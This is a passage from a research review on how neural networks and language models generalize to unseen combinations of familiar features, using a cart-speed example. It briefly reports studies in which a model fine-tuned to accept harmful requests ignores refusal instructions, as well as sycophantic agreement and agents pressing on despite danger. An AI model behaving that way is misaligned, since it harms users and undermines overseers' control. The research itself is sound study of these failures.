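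Šola and colleagues prove that their model can recover the interactions exactly, but only under strict assumptions. For example, the combined interaction terms must rise steadily with the noise, and g must not be a polynomial. They also give cases where some of these assumptions fail and different models fit the one-at-a-time data equally well. The neural networks they use in practice don't enforce all of the assumptions.

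Their results with real data are mixed. In a screen of 38 cancer drugs, they trained on single drugs and tested on 583 pairs. The mean squared error was 1.05 for their method, 1.68 for an additive neural model and 2.52 for an ordinary network. In a second, much larger screen, the additive model, which ignores interactions, did better than theirs (0.73 against 0.82). They also used 39 observations that varied one setting at a time to predict how a small network's error rate depends on five settings. Their method had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks, although its margin on one was less than 0.002.

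Interactions between features provide another source of indirect evidence. In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) first measures how much interactions matter to a task. He compares two ideal observers inferring a hidden variable from noisy signals. One tracks the probabilities of whole combinations of variables, and the other updates its belief about each variable separately. "Factorization regret" is the gap between their beliefs about the hidden variable, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The regret is zero when the task has only one relevant variable, and it grows with the number of interacting variables.

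Ignoring interactions lowered the second observer's accuracy, and in many cases more evidence made it increasingly confident in a wrong answer. Recurrent networks with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the output layer, levelled off at exactly the second observer's accuracy. Fully trained recurrent networks reached the accuracy of the first observer.

Schwarcz then set aside 10% of the variables. During training, at most one of these appeared at a time, always with ordinary variables. In the test, they appeared only with each other. The network represented each variable by vectors and calculated the interaction of any two from their vectors, so it could learn a variable's vectors from familiar pairings and use them in new ones, much as the transformer did with the angle of 47. This worked only when the world contained enough variables. With too few, the network learned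 about the ordinary variables, but what it learned didn't transfer.

Evidence can also come from the architecture. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. An ordinary network copied 12% of odd numbers correctly, because training had never adjusted the connections for a final 1. A convolutional network copied all of them correctly. It uses the same connections at every position, which in effect builds in the assumption that every position follows the same rule.

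In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) are sceptical of such successes. Their networks had to move or rotate an object in a small image. The object's shape, its colour and the required action each had two values, and the networks trained on four of the eight combinations. In the movement task, a transformer got about 40% of images right when the combination differed from a training combination in one feature, and two other standard networks got at most about 10%. None of the three got any images right for the combination that differed from every training case in at least two features.

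They also designed a network that tends to copy whole rows and columns of pixels. It solved the movement task perfectly, including the hardest combination, but failed on that combination in the rotation task, where copying rows and columns doesn't help. They argue that even its success on movement did not come from features it could recombine for other tasks. A good score on new combinations is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a general rule. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points to research that found the opposite mismatch, in which transformers had compositional representations but did not behave compositionally.

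A defender of the rule view can reply that this training data is nearly the sparsest possible. One combination can lie two steps from all four training combinations only if those four are a base case and three cases that each change one feature. No training example changes two features at once, so the data provide no direct evidence about interactions. The results refute the idea that seeing each feature value somewhere in training is enough, but they don't show what the same networks would do with broader coverage.

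### Combining skills learned separately

The same question applies to skills in language models. A model may have learned to do f and g separately, but never f followed by g. This is easier than the cart's blank cell in one respect, because the parts combine simply by feeding one result into the next. A model that writes down its intermediate results can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar steps. But it still has to recognize that the problem calls for this. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that when models learn from examples in a prompt, recognizing the composition and matching each skill to the right step are crucial.

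In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) find that ordinary networks learn to handle new combinations of task components simply with more data and larger models, as long as the training tasks sufficiently cover the space of possible tasks. This is compatible with the finding by Uselis and colleagues that quantity alone doesn't help, since more data fills in missing combinations when it is drawn from the whole space, but not when it repeats the combinations already there.

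Much recent work concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The sceptics' main finding is that practising skills one at a time isn't enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, trained models on each skill in a pair separately, with no problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to generalize to problems that combined them. Some transfer occurred when the two skills were conceptually close and training had reinforced both enough.

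In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each model only on single steps and another only on sequences of steps, for the same number of training rounds. The tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees, where a single step might be to insert 4 at position 2 of a list. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

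Training only on single steps made the model better at those steps but gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. The version trained on sequences improved on them and was about as good at single steps as the version trained only on single steps. The contrast was greatest on a task that involves working out several branches and then merging them. Every version handled the single steps almost perfectly, but the one trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as the problems grew longer. The researchers ran all the tasks on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found the same pattern on mixed sequences in two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

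He and colleagues give two reasons for this asymmetry. The first is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 30 steps correctly only about 55% of the time. The second is that carrying out a sequence produces intermediate states that may never occur in single-step training, so the model may have to apply a familiar operation to unfamiliar states. On this account, the test score overstated how broadly the model had learned the skill.

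The optimists' reply is that models do learn to combine skills if they practise combining some. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the task of predicting the result of functions that transform strings of text. They conclude that RL can teach a model genuinely new skills by composing ones it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) tests a similar idea with existing problems, by linking two of them so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. The researchers trained models with and without these linked pairs and then tested them on chains of three:

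| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without linked pairs | Accuracy with linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this improvement may come from practice with the format of linked problems, but the models also improved on standard tests, which don't use that format.

Researchers still dispute how much composition a model must have seen before RL begins. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied RL to chained algebra problems of three to five parts. If the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, RL extended the ability to longer chains. If it had included only the separate skills, RL produced no improvement. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because the models in the two studies had seen different amounts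 of other kinds of composition in pretraining, but neither study establishes this.

This dispute is part of a wider one over whether RL adds anything new. Critics point out that the advantage of RL-trained models shrinks when every model gets many attempts at each problem, which suggests that the original models could already find the answers, only less often. But *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that the gains on unfamiliar problems come from recombining familiar steps, whereas imitating worked solutions often limits a model to the solutions it has seen. Results from He and colleagues fit this argument: models that learned from worked solutions did well on problems of the trained size, but their accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, where RL-trained models held up better.

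Models that succeed at recombination can still handle some combinations better than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with smaller calculations as branches. After RL, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes they had never practised. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first, such as (a + b) × (c − d). They remained weak on expressions with most of the calculation nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even when the number of nested steps was the same.

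## The view that models select one learned behaviour or a default

A controller that never learned how wet floors and loads go together might use a single response instead of combining its responses to each. It could fall back on one fixed speed for every situation its training doesn't cover, or it could run a routine it already has, such as its wet-floor routine, as though the cart were empty.

### The best answer without looking at the input

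Suppose the engineer had to choose one speed for all situations, and the penalty in each familiar case was the squared error. The best choice would be the mean of the three trained speeds, 7 km/h. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this kind of answer the optimal constant solution. (They are a different team from the Kang and colleagues of the video experiments.) It is the single output c that minimizes the average training loss

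(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the N trained outputs and L is the loss function. With absolute instead of squared errors, the cart's constant would be the median, 6 km/h. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the share of each label in the training data. If 10% of the training photographs show cats, it gives "cat" a probability of 10%.

Blending also gives 7 km/h if all three familiar cases have equal weight. But a blend changes with the input, whereas the constant is the same for a cart with two hazards and a cart with dead sensors.

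Kang, Setlur and colleagues propose that a network's output moves towards this constant as its input becomes less like the training data, at least for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. They trained networks on eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The differences between the training and test data included noise, blur, sketches in place of photographs, new subclasses of familiar objects, and patients from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not distinguish the two, and 1 meant it always could.

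The higher this score, the closer the predictions were to the constant. The trend held fairly consistently for three loss functions and for both image and text networks. Networks that also predicted their own margin of error predicted a larger one on unfamiliar inputs, so they weren't just producing smaller numbers. The evidence from the product reviews is weaker because the researchers kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger, and a model's errors are often its less confident predictions anyway.

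Kang, Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the signal weakening as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming signal by a grid of weights and adds numbers called biases, which don't depend on the input. Training adapts the weights to the directions in which the training inputs vary. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies partly in other directions, so the multiplication preserves less of it. This loss builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the researchers calculated what their networks would produce if the signal in a late layer were zero, the output closely matched the optimal constant. They also prove, for a simplified kind of deep ReLU network, that the output becomes small unless the signal in each layer lies close to a single direction.

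They report two exceptions. The first is adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead a classifier. These produced stronger internal signals than ordinary images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second is a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but adding random bright and dark pixels raised them. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

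*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes other networks that extend the last straight piece of their learned function instead of settling on a constant, so their output grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. The difference is partly due to design. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed one, and normalization layers keep internal signals within bounds. The paper argues that falling back on a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because a plausible middling value attracts less suspicion. At 7 km/h, the wet, loaded cart would look normal, but it would be going faster than it does with either hazard alone.

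### Whether the default reaches unseen combinations

None of the eight data sets held out a combination of familiar feature values. The furniture classifier, for example, was trained only on product photographs, so clip art was a new style rather than a new pairing of a familiar style with a familiar object.

The proposed mechanism also gives a reason to doubt that the result applies to new combinations of familiar features. When the cart carries a load on a wet floor, both of its sensors give readings as strong as any in training, so the signal needn't fade. The age estimates also support this doubt. The noisy faces were unfamiliar as a whole, but they apparently contained a cue that the network had learned to use, and its output followed that cue.

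A high unfamiliarity score isn't conclusive either. A classifier could easily learn to separate wet, loaded carts from all the others, but this would only show that the group is recognizable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that even a subset of the training data can get a high score if its members share some feature, even though a network would handle that subset well.

Some of the experiments in earlier sections come closer to testing this directly, and they mostly count against the idea that models fall back on a default. The eight-colour model of del Río and colleagues did worse on new pairings than it would have done by relying on the overall mix of shapes, and the video generators turned a red square into a red ball, not an average of the training videos.

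The strongest support for a default comes from the look-up table, an extreme case in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, which returns its baseline of 7 km/h for the blank cell. A model that stores each combination as a separate item could therefore plausibly return a default for unseen combinations, but most of the trained networks described so far did not behave that way.

### Policies tied to a context

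Selecting a policy is different from copying an output. A controller that copies its output for the wet, empty cart reuses only the speed, 5 km/h, while one that selects its wet-floor policy also brakes early and takes wide turns, and can do so on a route it has never driven. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin similarly applied a general skill to new levels, but used it in the wrong way.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a reason to expect networks to reuse outputs from training. If a new input and a familiar one produce the same internal signal in some layer, later layers can't separate them, so both get the same output. Training does nothing to prevent this for new combinations. A network with two yes-or-no outputs may therefore produce only the pairs of answers that occurred in training, even when the right answer is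 a new pair.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to hold several policies. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice science question and wrote sample replies for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name, so the name shows which policy is active.

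In the first stage, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 such replies. These covered 375 questions, each with every combination of label and character. Afterwards the model replied as Alice and as Bob about half the time each, whatever the label.

In the second stage, the researchers applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model soon replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while its accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so lost knowledge does not explain the drop. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model replied mostly as Bob and its accuracy under label A fell sharply.

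They explain this with a simple formula. Suppose the model's behaviour is

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

where πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives reply y to prompt x, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. Reinforcement learning then changes only the weights and leaves the policies as they are. Each weight depends on an adjustable score, which training changes at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i in training and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward falls to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward while others do worse, the one that started with the most weight extends its lead.

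The result about ties applies to the cart. Suppose its controller mixes three policies: one that puts the floor first, one that puts the load first, and a poor one that ignores both. The first two are right in all three familiar cases and earn the same reward. As training removes the poor policy, it also widens whatever lead one of the other two happened to have over the other, although nothing in the data favours it. That lead then influences how the cart drives on a wet floor with a load.

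The effect also appeared with more than two policies and in other models. Barzdukas and colleagues trained 20 policies into a model, one for each way of choosing three of six labels to answer under. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answers under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero. It also fell to zero in three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. The separation was less complete when the policies differed in the language of their reasoning instead of a name. A model that had learned to reason in Chinese under label B sometimes went back to English under label A and very occasionally answered correctly there.

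In another version, the labels were years. Each policy answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The 2024 policy made up 80% of the training replies. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 made the 2025 policy dominant (81% of replies), and further training on questions labelled 2026 did the same for the 2026 policy (96%). Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

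The researchers say that their construction is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They found it hard to relax several of its simplifications at once. The experiments show that a model can hold separate policies and switch between them, but the researchers built those policies in. Each prompt in the main experiments carried only one label, so those experiments don't show what the model would do with both labels together.

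### Averaging and switching

Riché's "mixed policy" could mean averaging the learned behaviours or switching between them at random from run to run, and only the spread of outputs distinguishes the two. An averaging controller drives the wet, loaded cart at 5.5 km/h every time, while a switching controller drives it at 5 km/h on half the runs and 6 km/h on the other half. Apart from ordinary noise, the standard deviation is zero for averaging and 0.5 km/h for switching.

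The loss function affects whether a model learns to average or to switch. If the right speed is s, the expected squared error is (5.5 − s)² for averaging and (5.5 − s)² + 0.25 for switching. Training with squared error therefore favours averaging when the data fit two answers equally well. A model that outputs probabilities can instead give each answer a probability of one half.

Repeating the same input doesn't always reveal a lottery. A controller might choose between its policies according to some irrelevant detail, such as the time of day, and the engineer would have to vary that detail to see the different policies. With language models, the sampling method can also hide a lottery. At a setting called temperature zero, a model always gives its most probable reply, so a policy with a 51% share can appear every time. Barzdukas and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured accuracy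 under label A at temperature zero. It rose only from 40% to 63% during reinforcement learning, although Alice's share of the replies doubled. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy doubled as expected, from 30% to 60%.

### Prompts that demonstrate two tasks

Language models can pick up a task from solved examples in a prompt, so researchers can easily mix tasks by mixing examples. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on ten tasks, each of which was to add a different digit from 0 to 9 to a two-digit number. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then gave the model prompts that mixed examples of adding 2 and adding 6, two familiar tasks it had never seen together.

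Given the number 40 and equal numbers of examples of adding 2 and adding 6, a model that averaged the tasks would answer 44. This answer was available to the model because it had also been trained to add 4. Instead, it gave roughly half the probability to 42 and half to 46. When the researchers changed the proportions of the examples, the probabilities shifted accordingly. This is strong evidence for switching between tasks rather than averaging them, though only in a small model.

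Large pretrained models also spread their probability over several tasks, but less evenly. In one test, the prompt contained 20 sums answered in digits, 20 in English, 20 in French and 20 in Spanish. For one such prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, rather than 25% each. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally matched the proportions in the prompt better. But Xiong and colleagues note that once a model has produced the first piece of its answer, it tends to continue with a single task.

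However, what happens inside the model seems closer to averaging. Researchers can extract a "task vector", a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a particular task. When Xiong and colleagues mixed two tasks in a prompt, the resulting vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting an average of two task vectors into Llama-3 8B also made it assign probability to both tasks' answers. But the inserted averages produced more irrelevant answers than the mixed prompts did, so averaging doesn't fully explain how the model responds to mixed prompts.

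Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, explain what sets the weights in such an average. They trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the rolls of a biased die, where each sequence came from one die in a fixed collection. The weights on the task vectors approximated the probability of each die given the rolls so far. Suppose there are two equally common dice, one of which lands on six half the time and the other a tenth of the time. After a single six, the first die is five times as likely as the second, and the chance of another six is

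5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.43

As more rolls come in, nearly all the weight moves to one die. The model mixes its tasks only while the evidence is unclear about which one applies.

Mixed prompts provide limited evidence about unseen combinations. A prompt with two kinds of examples is ambiguous because either task could be the intended one. A loaded cart on a wet floor isn't ambiguous, because both features are present. More evidence would not favour one learned behaviour over the other, and the right speed may differ from both learned speeds. Yan and colleagues also found that transformers trained on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks could often handle new ones. The models used internal directions almost at right angles to those of the known tasks, so they were not mixing existing task vectors.

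A sudden change of task within a prompt is harder for a model than a steady mixture. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on prompts in which the examples all followed a linear function or all followed a quadratic one, then tested them on prompts that changed from one kind to the other. The models made larger errors on the quadratic function when more linear examples came before it. Additional quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each one helped less than the last. The models recovered fastest if training had covered linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards, and they were least robust if it had alternated between them at random. The old task evidently keeps some influence after the change, which would not happen if the models switched completely to the new one. But Rød and colleagues report average errors rather than the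 predictions themselves, so the models could have been averaging two functions or fitting a poor function to all the examples.

### Instructions that conflict with training

Prompts can also conflict with how a model has learned to behave without instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) during training. They then tested both the fine-tuned and original models with system prompts containing instructions to refuse or accept such requests.

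| System prompt | Original model accepts | Fine-tuned model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

Where training and instruction conflicted, neither fully determined the result. Each reply was counted only as an acceptance or a refusal, so the 26.2% acceptance rate doesn't show that the model blended two policies. The model may have accepted the same quarter of the requests every time, which would mean that its selection depended on the request. Or it may have accepted each request about a quarter of the time, which would mean that its selection was random. These figures couldn't reveal an average in the strict sense, such as a reply that partly helps.

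Zhao and colleagues suggest that a default persona, the character a model adopts without special instructions, influences the model's behaviour in all contexts. This default is a whole way of behaving, unlike the constant output that Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe. What the model learns in training should spread widely if the training context resembles the default, but stay within that context if it is very different.

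To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. For each system prompt, they measured how far it shifted the model's internal activity from that with no system prompt. The greater this shift was before training, the more the behaviour stayed within the context it was trained in, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

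They also changed the distance directly, by first training a model with a "playful" system prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no system prompt, and then teaching it new behaviours. For agreeing with users' wrong answers, the gap between the rate in the training context and the average rate elsewhere fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. For mentioning goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. This is good evidence that similarity to the default matters, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the behaviour.

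*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) proposes a related mechanism without a special default. If a model represents a new query much like the queries in its fine-tuning data, it may repeat the behaviour it learned from them. Reducing this similarity during fine-tuning made that less likely. In both accounts, the model selects a behaviour according to which known context the input resembles. This is close to copying, except that the model reuses a whole policy instead of a single output.

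### Making the default a cautious one

If a model falls back on a default, its designer may be able to choose a safe one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tried this with image classifiers that could abstain. A correct label scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Under this scoring, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

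They trained a network to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for always giving the same label is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

while abstaining always earns 0. A network that falls back on these averages therefore abstains. On four data sets, the reward-predicting networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and they earned increasingly more than ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained. The researchers don't claim that this is the best method available, only that the choice of what to predict changes the default.

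Whether the same method would protect the cart depends on how its controller handles the blank cell. Suppose the trained speed earns 1 point in each familiar situation, any other speed loses 4 points, and stopping to call the engineer earns 0. The controller predicts the reward for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. The table shows what it would predict for the wet, loaded cart under three of the explanations.

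| How the controller predicts rewards | 5 km/h | 6 km/h | 10 km/h | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back on the training average | −2.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0 |
| Averages the two nearest cases | −1.5 | −1.5 | −4 | 0 |
| Adds the effects of floor and load | 1 | 1 | −9 | 0 |

The first two controllers stop. The third predicts a full reward at both 5 and 6 km/h and drives on. For 5 km/h, it adds the rewards in the two nearest cases and subtracts the reward for the dry, empty cart: 1 + (−4) − (−4) = 1. A controller that copies the wet, empty cart also drives on, at 5 km/h. A cautious default therefore doesn't protect the cart if the controller confidently combines or copies what it has learned.

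Another approach is to detect unfamiliar situations separately and ask for help. In tests on CoinRun and a maze game, researchers let agents call on a mentor, another agent that had trained on the changed levels. Asking for help when a level was taking too long worked better than sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which did poorly. This is consistent with the problem of unseen combinations, because a coin in the middle of a level looks much like any other coin. But the simple rule works only if delay is harmless. A loaded cart going too fast on a wet floor may crash before the rule triggers a request for help.

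An instruction can give language-model agents a cautious option. In one set of experiments, agents tended to continue despite signs of danger. When the researchers told them that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, average safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on scales from 0 to 3. This method doesn't depend on the model's internal signals fading, but the agent still has to recognize that familiar circumstances may be dangerous in combination.

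## Tests that tell these explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a speed for the wet, loaded cart. The last column shows the prediction if the engineer had trained the dry, empty cart at 9 km/h instead of 10 and kept the other two speeds.

| Explanation | Predicted speed | With a dry, empty speed of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending the two nearest cases | 5.5 km/h | 5.5 km/h |
| Blending all three cases | 6.2 km/h | 6.0 km/h |
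| One feature decides | 5 km/h (floor) or 6 km/h (load) | no change |
| Adding up the parts | 1 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Adding, with partial memorizing | 4.9 km/h | 5.0 km/h |
| Multiplying (a rule) | 3 km/h | 3.3 km/h |
| Falling back on a default | 7 km/h | 6.7 km/h |
| Selecting a policy | 5 km/h on some runs, 6 km/h on others | no change |

A single speed does little to show which explanation is right. A controller that drives at 5 km/h may be following the floor, copying its speed for an empty cart on a wet floor, or running its wet-floor policy on this occasion. One that drives at 7 km/h may be using a default or averaging all three cases equally. Partial memorizing is the hardest to recognize because it can match any speed in the middle column, depending on how much weight the controller gives the exact pair.

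Retraining with one changed speed is more informative, because it shows which familiar cases the answer depends on. Lowering the dry, empty speed raises the answer if the controller adds or multiplies, and lowers it if the controller uses the mean or blends all three cases. This test isn't decisive either, because the partial memorizer's answer also falls if the exact pair accounts for more than about 45% of the similarity.

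### A test borrowed from psychology

People sometimes sort objects by a rule and sometimes by their resemblance to objects they remember. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts psychologists' experiments for telling the two apart to machine learning. Generalization is exemplar-based if the learner judges a new input by its similarity to familiar cases across all features, and rule-based if it uses only the few features that determine the answer.

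In one illustration, a learner sees coloured shapes with the made-up names "dax" and "fep". Green objects are daxes and purple ones are feps, regardless of shape. The test object is always a green circle, but the training objects vary by condition.

| Condition | Training objects | Rule learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
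| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | Dax | Either |

Under cue conflict, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. Kang and colleagues used this two-cell design for their videos. In the zero-shot condition, the learner has never seen a circle, so the test contains a new feature value. Partial exposure has the same layout as the cart example, with three filled cells and one blank.

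The only difference between cue conflict and partial exposure is the purple diamond. It changes a rule learner's answer, because diamonds now have both names and only a colour rule still fits all the examples. An exemplar learner stays undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle and so doesn't affect the learner's answer.

Going from zero shot to partial exposure adds the purple circle instead and reverses the effects. The colour rule already fits the new object, so the rule learner doesn't need to change. The exemplar learner now has a fep that shares the test object's shape, which counts as much as the dax that shares its colour.

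Dasgupta and colleagues turn these comparisons into two measures, using accuracy on the held-out combination:

feature-level bias = accuracy under cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = accuracy under zero shot − accuracy under partial exposure

The first measure runs from −0.5, when the learner always follows the irrelevant feature, to 0.5, when it always follows the relevant one. The second is zero for a rule learner and positive for an exemplar learner. An exemplar learner that weighs both features equally and guesses when they conflict scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the second measure.

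### Results for simple models, text and photographs

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried the measures on points in a plane, using models whose behaviour they already understood. The points formed four clusters, one for each combination of two features. Neither feature was easier to learn, so accuracy under cue conflict was exactly at chance.

A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, had a propensity of zero. Adding the product of the two features as an extra input made the propensity clearly positive. Penalizing the squared size of the weights then reduced the propensity, and penalizing their absolute size, which pushes unneeded weights to zero, removed it. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, had a high propensity, especially when only close points counted as similar. Neural networks fell in between. A network with one layer of 16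 units was more exemplar-based than a network with one layer of two, but arranging 16 units in four layers made little further difference.

For text, they trained a small LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which occurs about equally often in both kinds of review. In the zero-shot condition, the network had never seen the word and still judged 84% of the held-out reviews correctly. Partial exposure added reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained the word, and accuracy fell to 30.1%, giving a propensity of 0.54. Accuracy under cue conflict was 19.7%, so the network also had a strong bias towards the irrelevant word.

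For photographs, they trained residual networks of many sizes on six pairs of attributes from CelebA. The propensity was never significantly below zero. It varied with how easy the attributes were to learn, but the trend across pairs implied it would be above zero even if both attributes were equally easy. Network size made no difference.

Blond men are rare in CelebA, and one small network learned to tell men from women without seeing any. It classified blond men correctly 60.2% of the time when its training data included blond women, and 75.1% when the researchers removed those photographs. Similarly, when the task was to recognize blond hair, removing the men with other hair colours raised accuracy from 49.8% to 68.2%. An exemplar account easily explains both results, since the removed photographs resembled the test photographs but had the opposite label.

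The networks might instead have learned the correlation of 0.58 that partial exposure creates between the irrelevant feature and the label. As a control, the researchers trained on other mixtures with the same correlation, and accuracy came much closer to the zero-shot level. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine accuracy. But one eighth of the photographs in the control belonged to the combination that had been missing, so the test combination was no longer unseen, and the control can't establish that comparison with exemplars caused the errors.

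### What the propensity leaves open

The test doesn't distinguish adding from following a rule, because the linear classifier used as the example of a rule learner is itself an additive model. A propensity of zero is therefore evidence against blending, but it doesn't show that a model has learned anything beyond a sum.

A high propensity is ambiguous too, because a partial memorizer can produce it. Suppose a cart's controller must output +1 ("slow") on a wet floor and −1 ("fast") on a dry one, whatever the load. Let a shared floor account for 10% of the similarity, a shared load for 60% and the exact pair for 30%. A kernel machine with this similarity function gives the following outputs for the wet, loaded cart:

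| Condition | Kernel machine's output | Film-review network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | −0.50 (wrong) | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | +0.25 (right) | 84% |
| Partial exposure | −0.21 (wrong) | 30.1% |

The order is the same as for the film-review network. A pure exemplar learner should do equally well under cue conflict and partial exposure, but the network did about ten points better under partial exposure. That seems to favour the partial memorizer. However, partial exposure also halves the share of misleading reviews in the training data, which could also improve a similarity-weighted average.

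### Learning from a prompt and learning from training

The cart's controller learns by adjusting its parameters, or weights, but a language model can also learn from examples in its prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues ran the partial-exposure test on transformers with both kinds of learning in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022). Each input was a list of 64 numbers, with one feature in the first half and the other in the second, and neither feature was more prominent.

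The test of learning from weights kept the labels fixed throughout training, and the transformer labelled the unseen combination entirely by the relevant feature. The test of learning from the prompt used a transformer trained on sequences in which the labels changed at random, so that it had to read them from the preceding examples. It was then given sequences with three of the four combinations and asked about the fourth. It chose each of the two competing labels about equally often, as an exemplar learner would. The sequences also contained a third label, so random guessing would not have produced this split.

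They then tested pretrained language models with words for colours and shapes, and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters favoured colour even when colour and shape were equally predictive, so the researchers measured how much more often it followed each feature when the examples singled that feature out. The rate rose for both colour and shape, which makes the model partly rule-based. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and practically absent at 1 billion.

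Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains many rule-like patterns and that larger models are better at picking them up. In support, they found that a small transformer began to use its prompt in a rule-based way after training on sequences that required a rule. Enlarging the small transformers didn't have this effect. But they didn't vary the training data of the large language models, so the explanation for those models is still a hypothesis.

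The purely rule-based result for weights is hard to reconcile with the exemplar-based LSTM and residual networks. The inputs may explain part of the difference. The transformer received its two features in separate halves of the input, while a network given photographs has to find the features first. A sum would also have given the transformer's answers. Only one feature matters in the test, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures that Hu and colleagues found in arithmetic, where both numbers matter.

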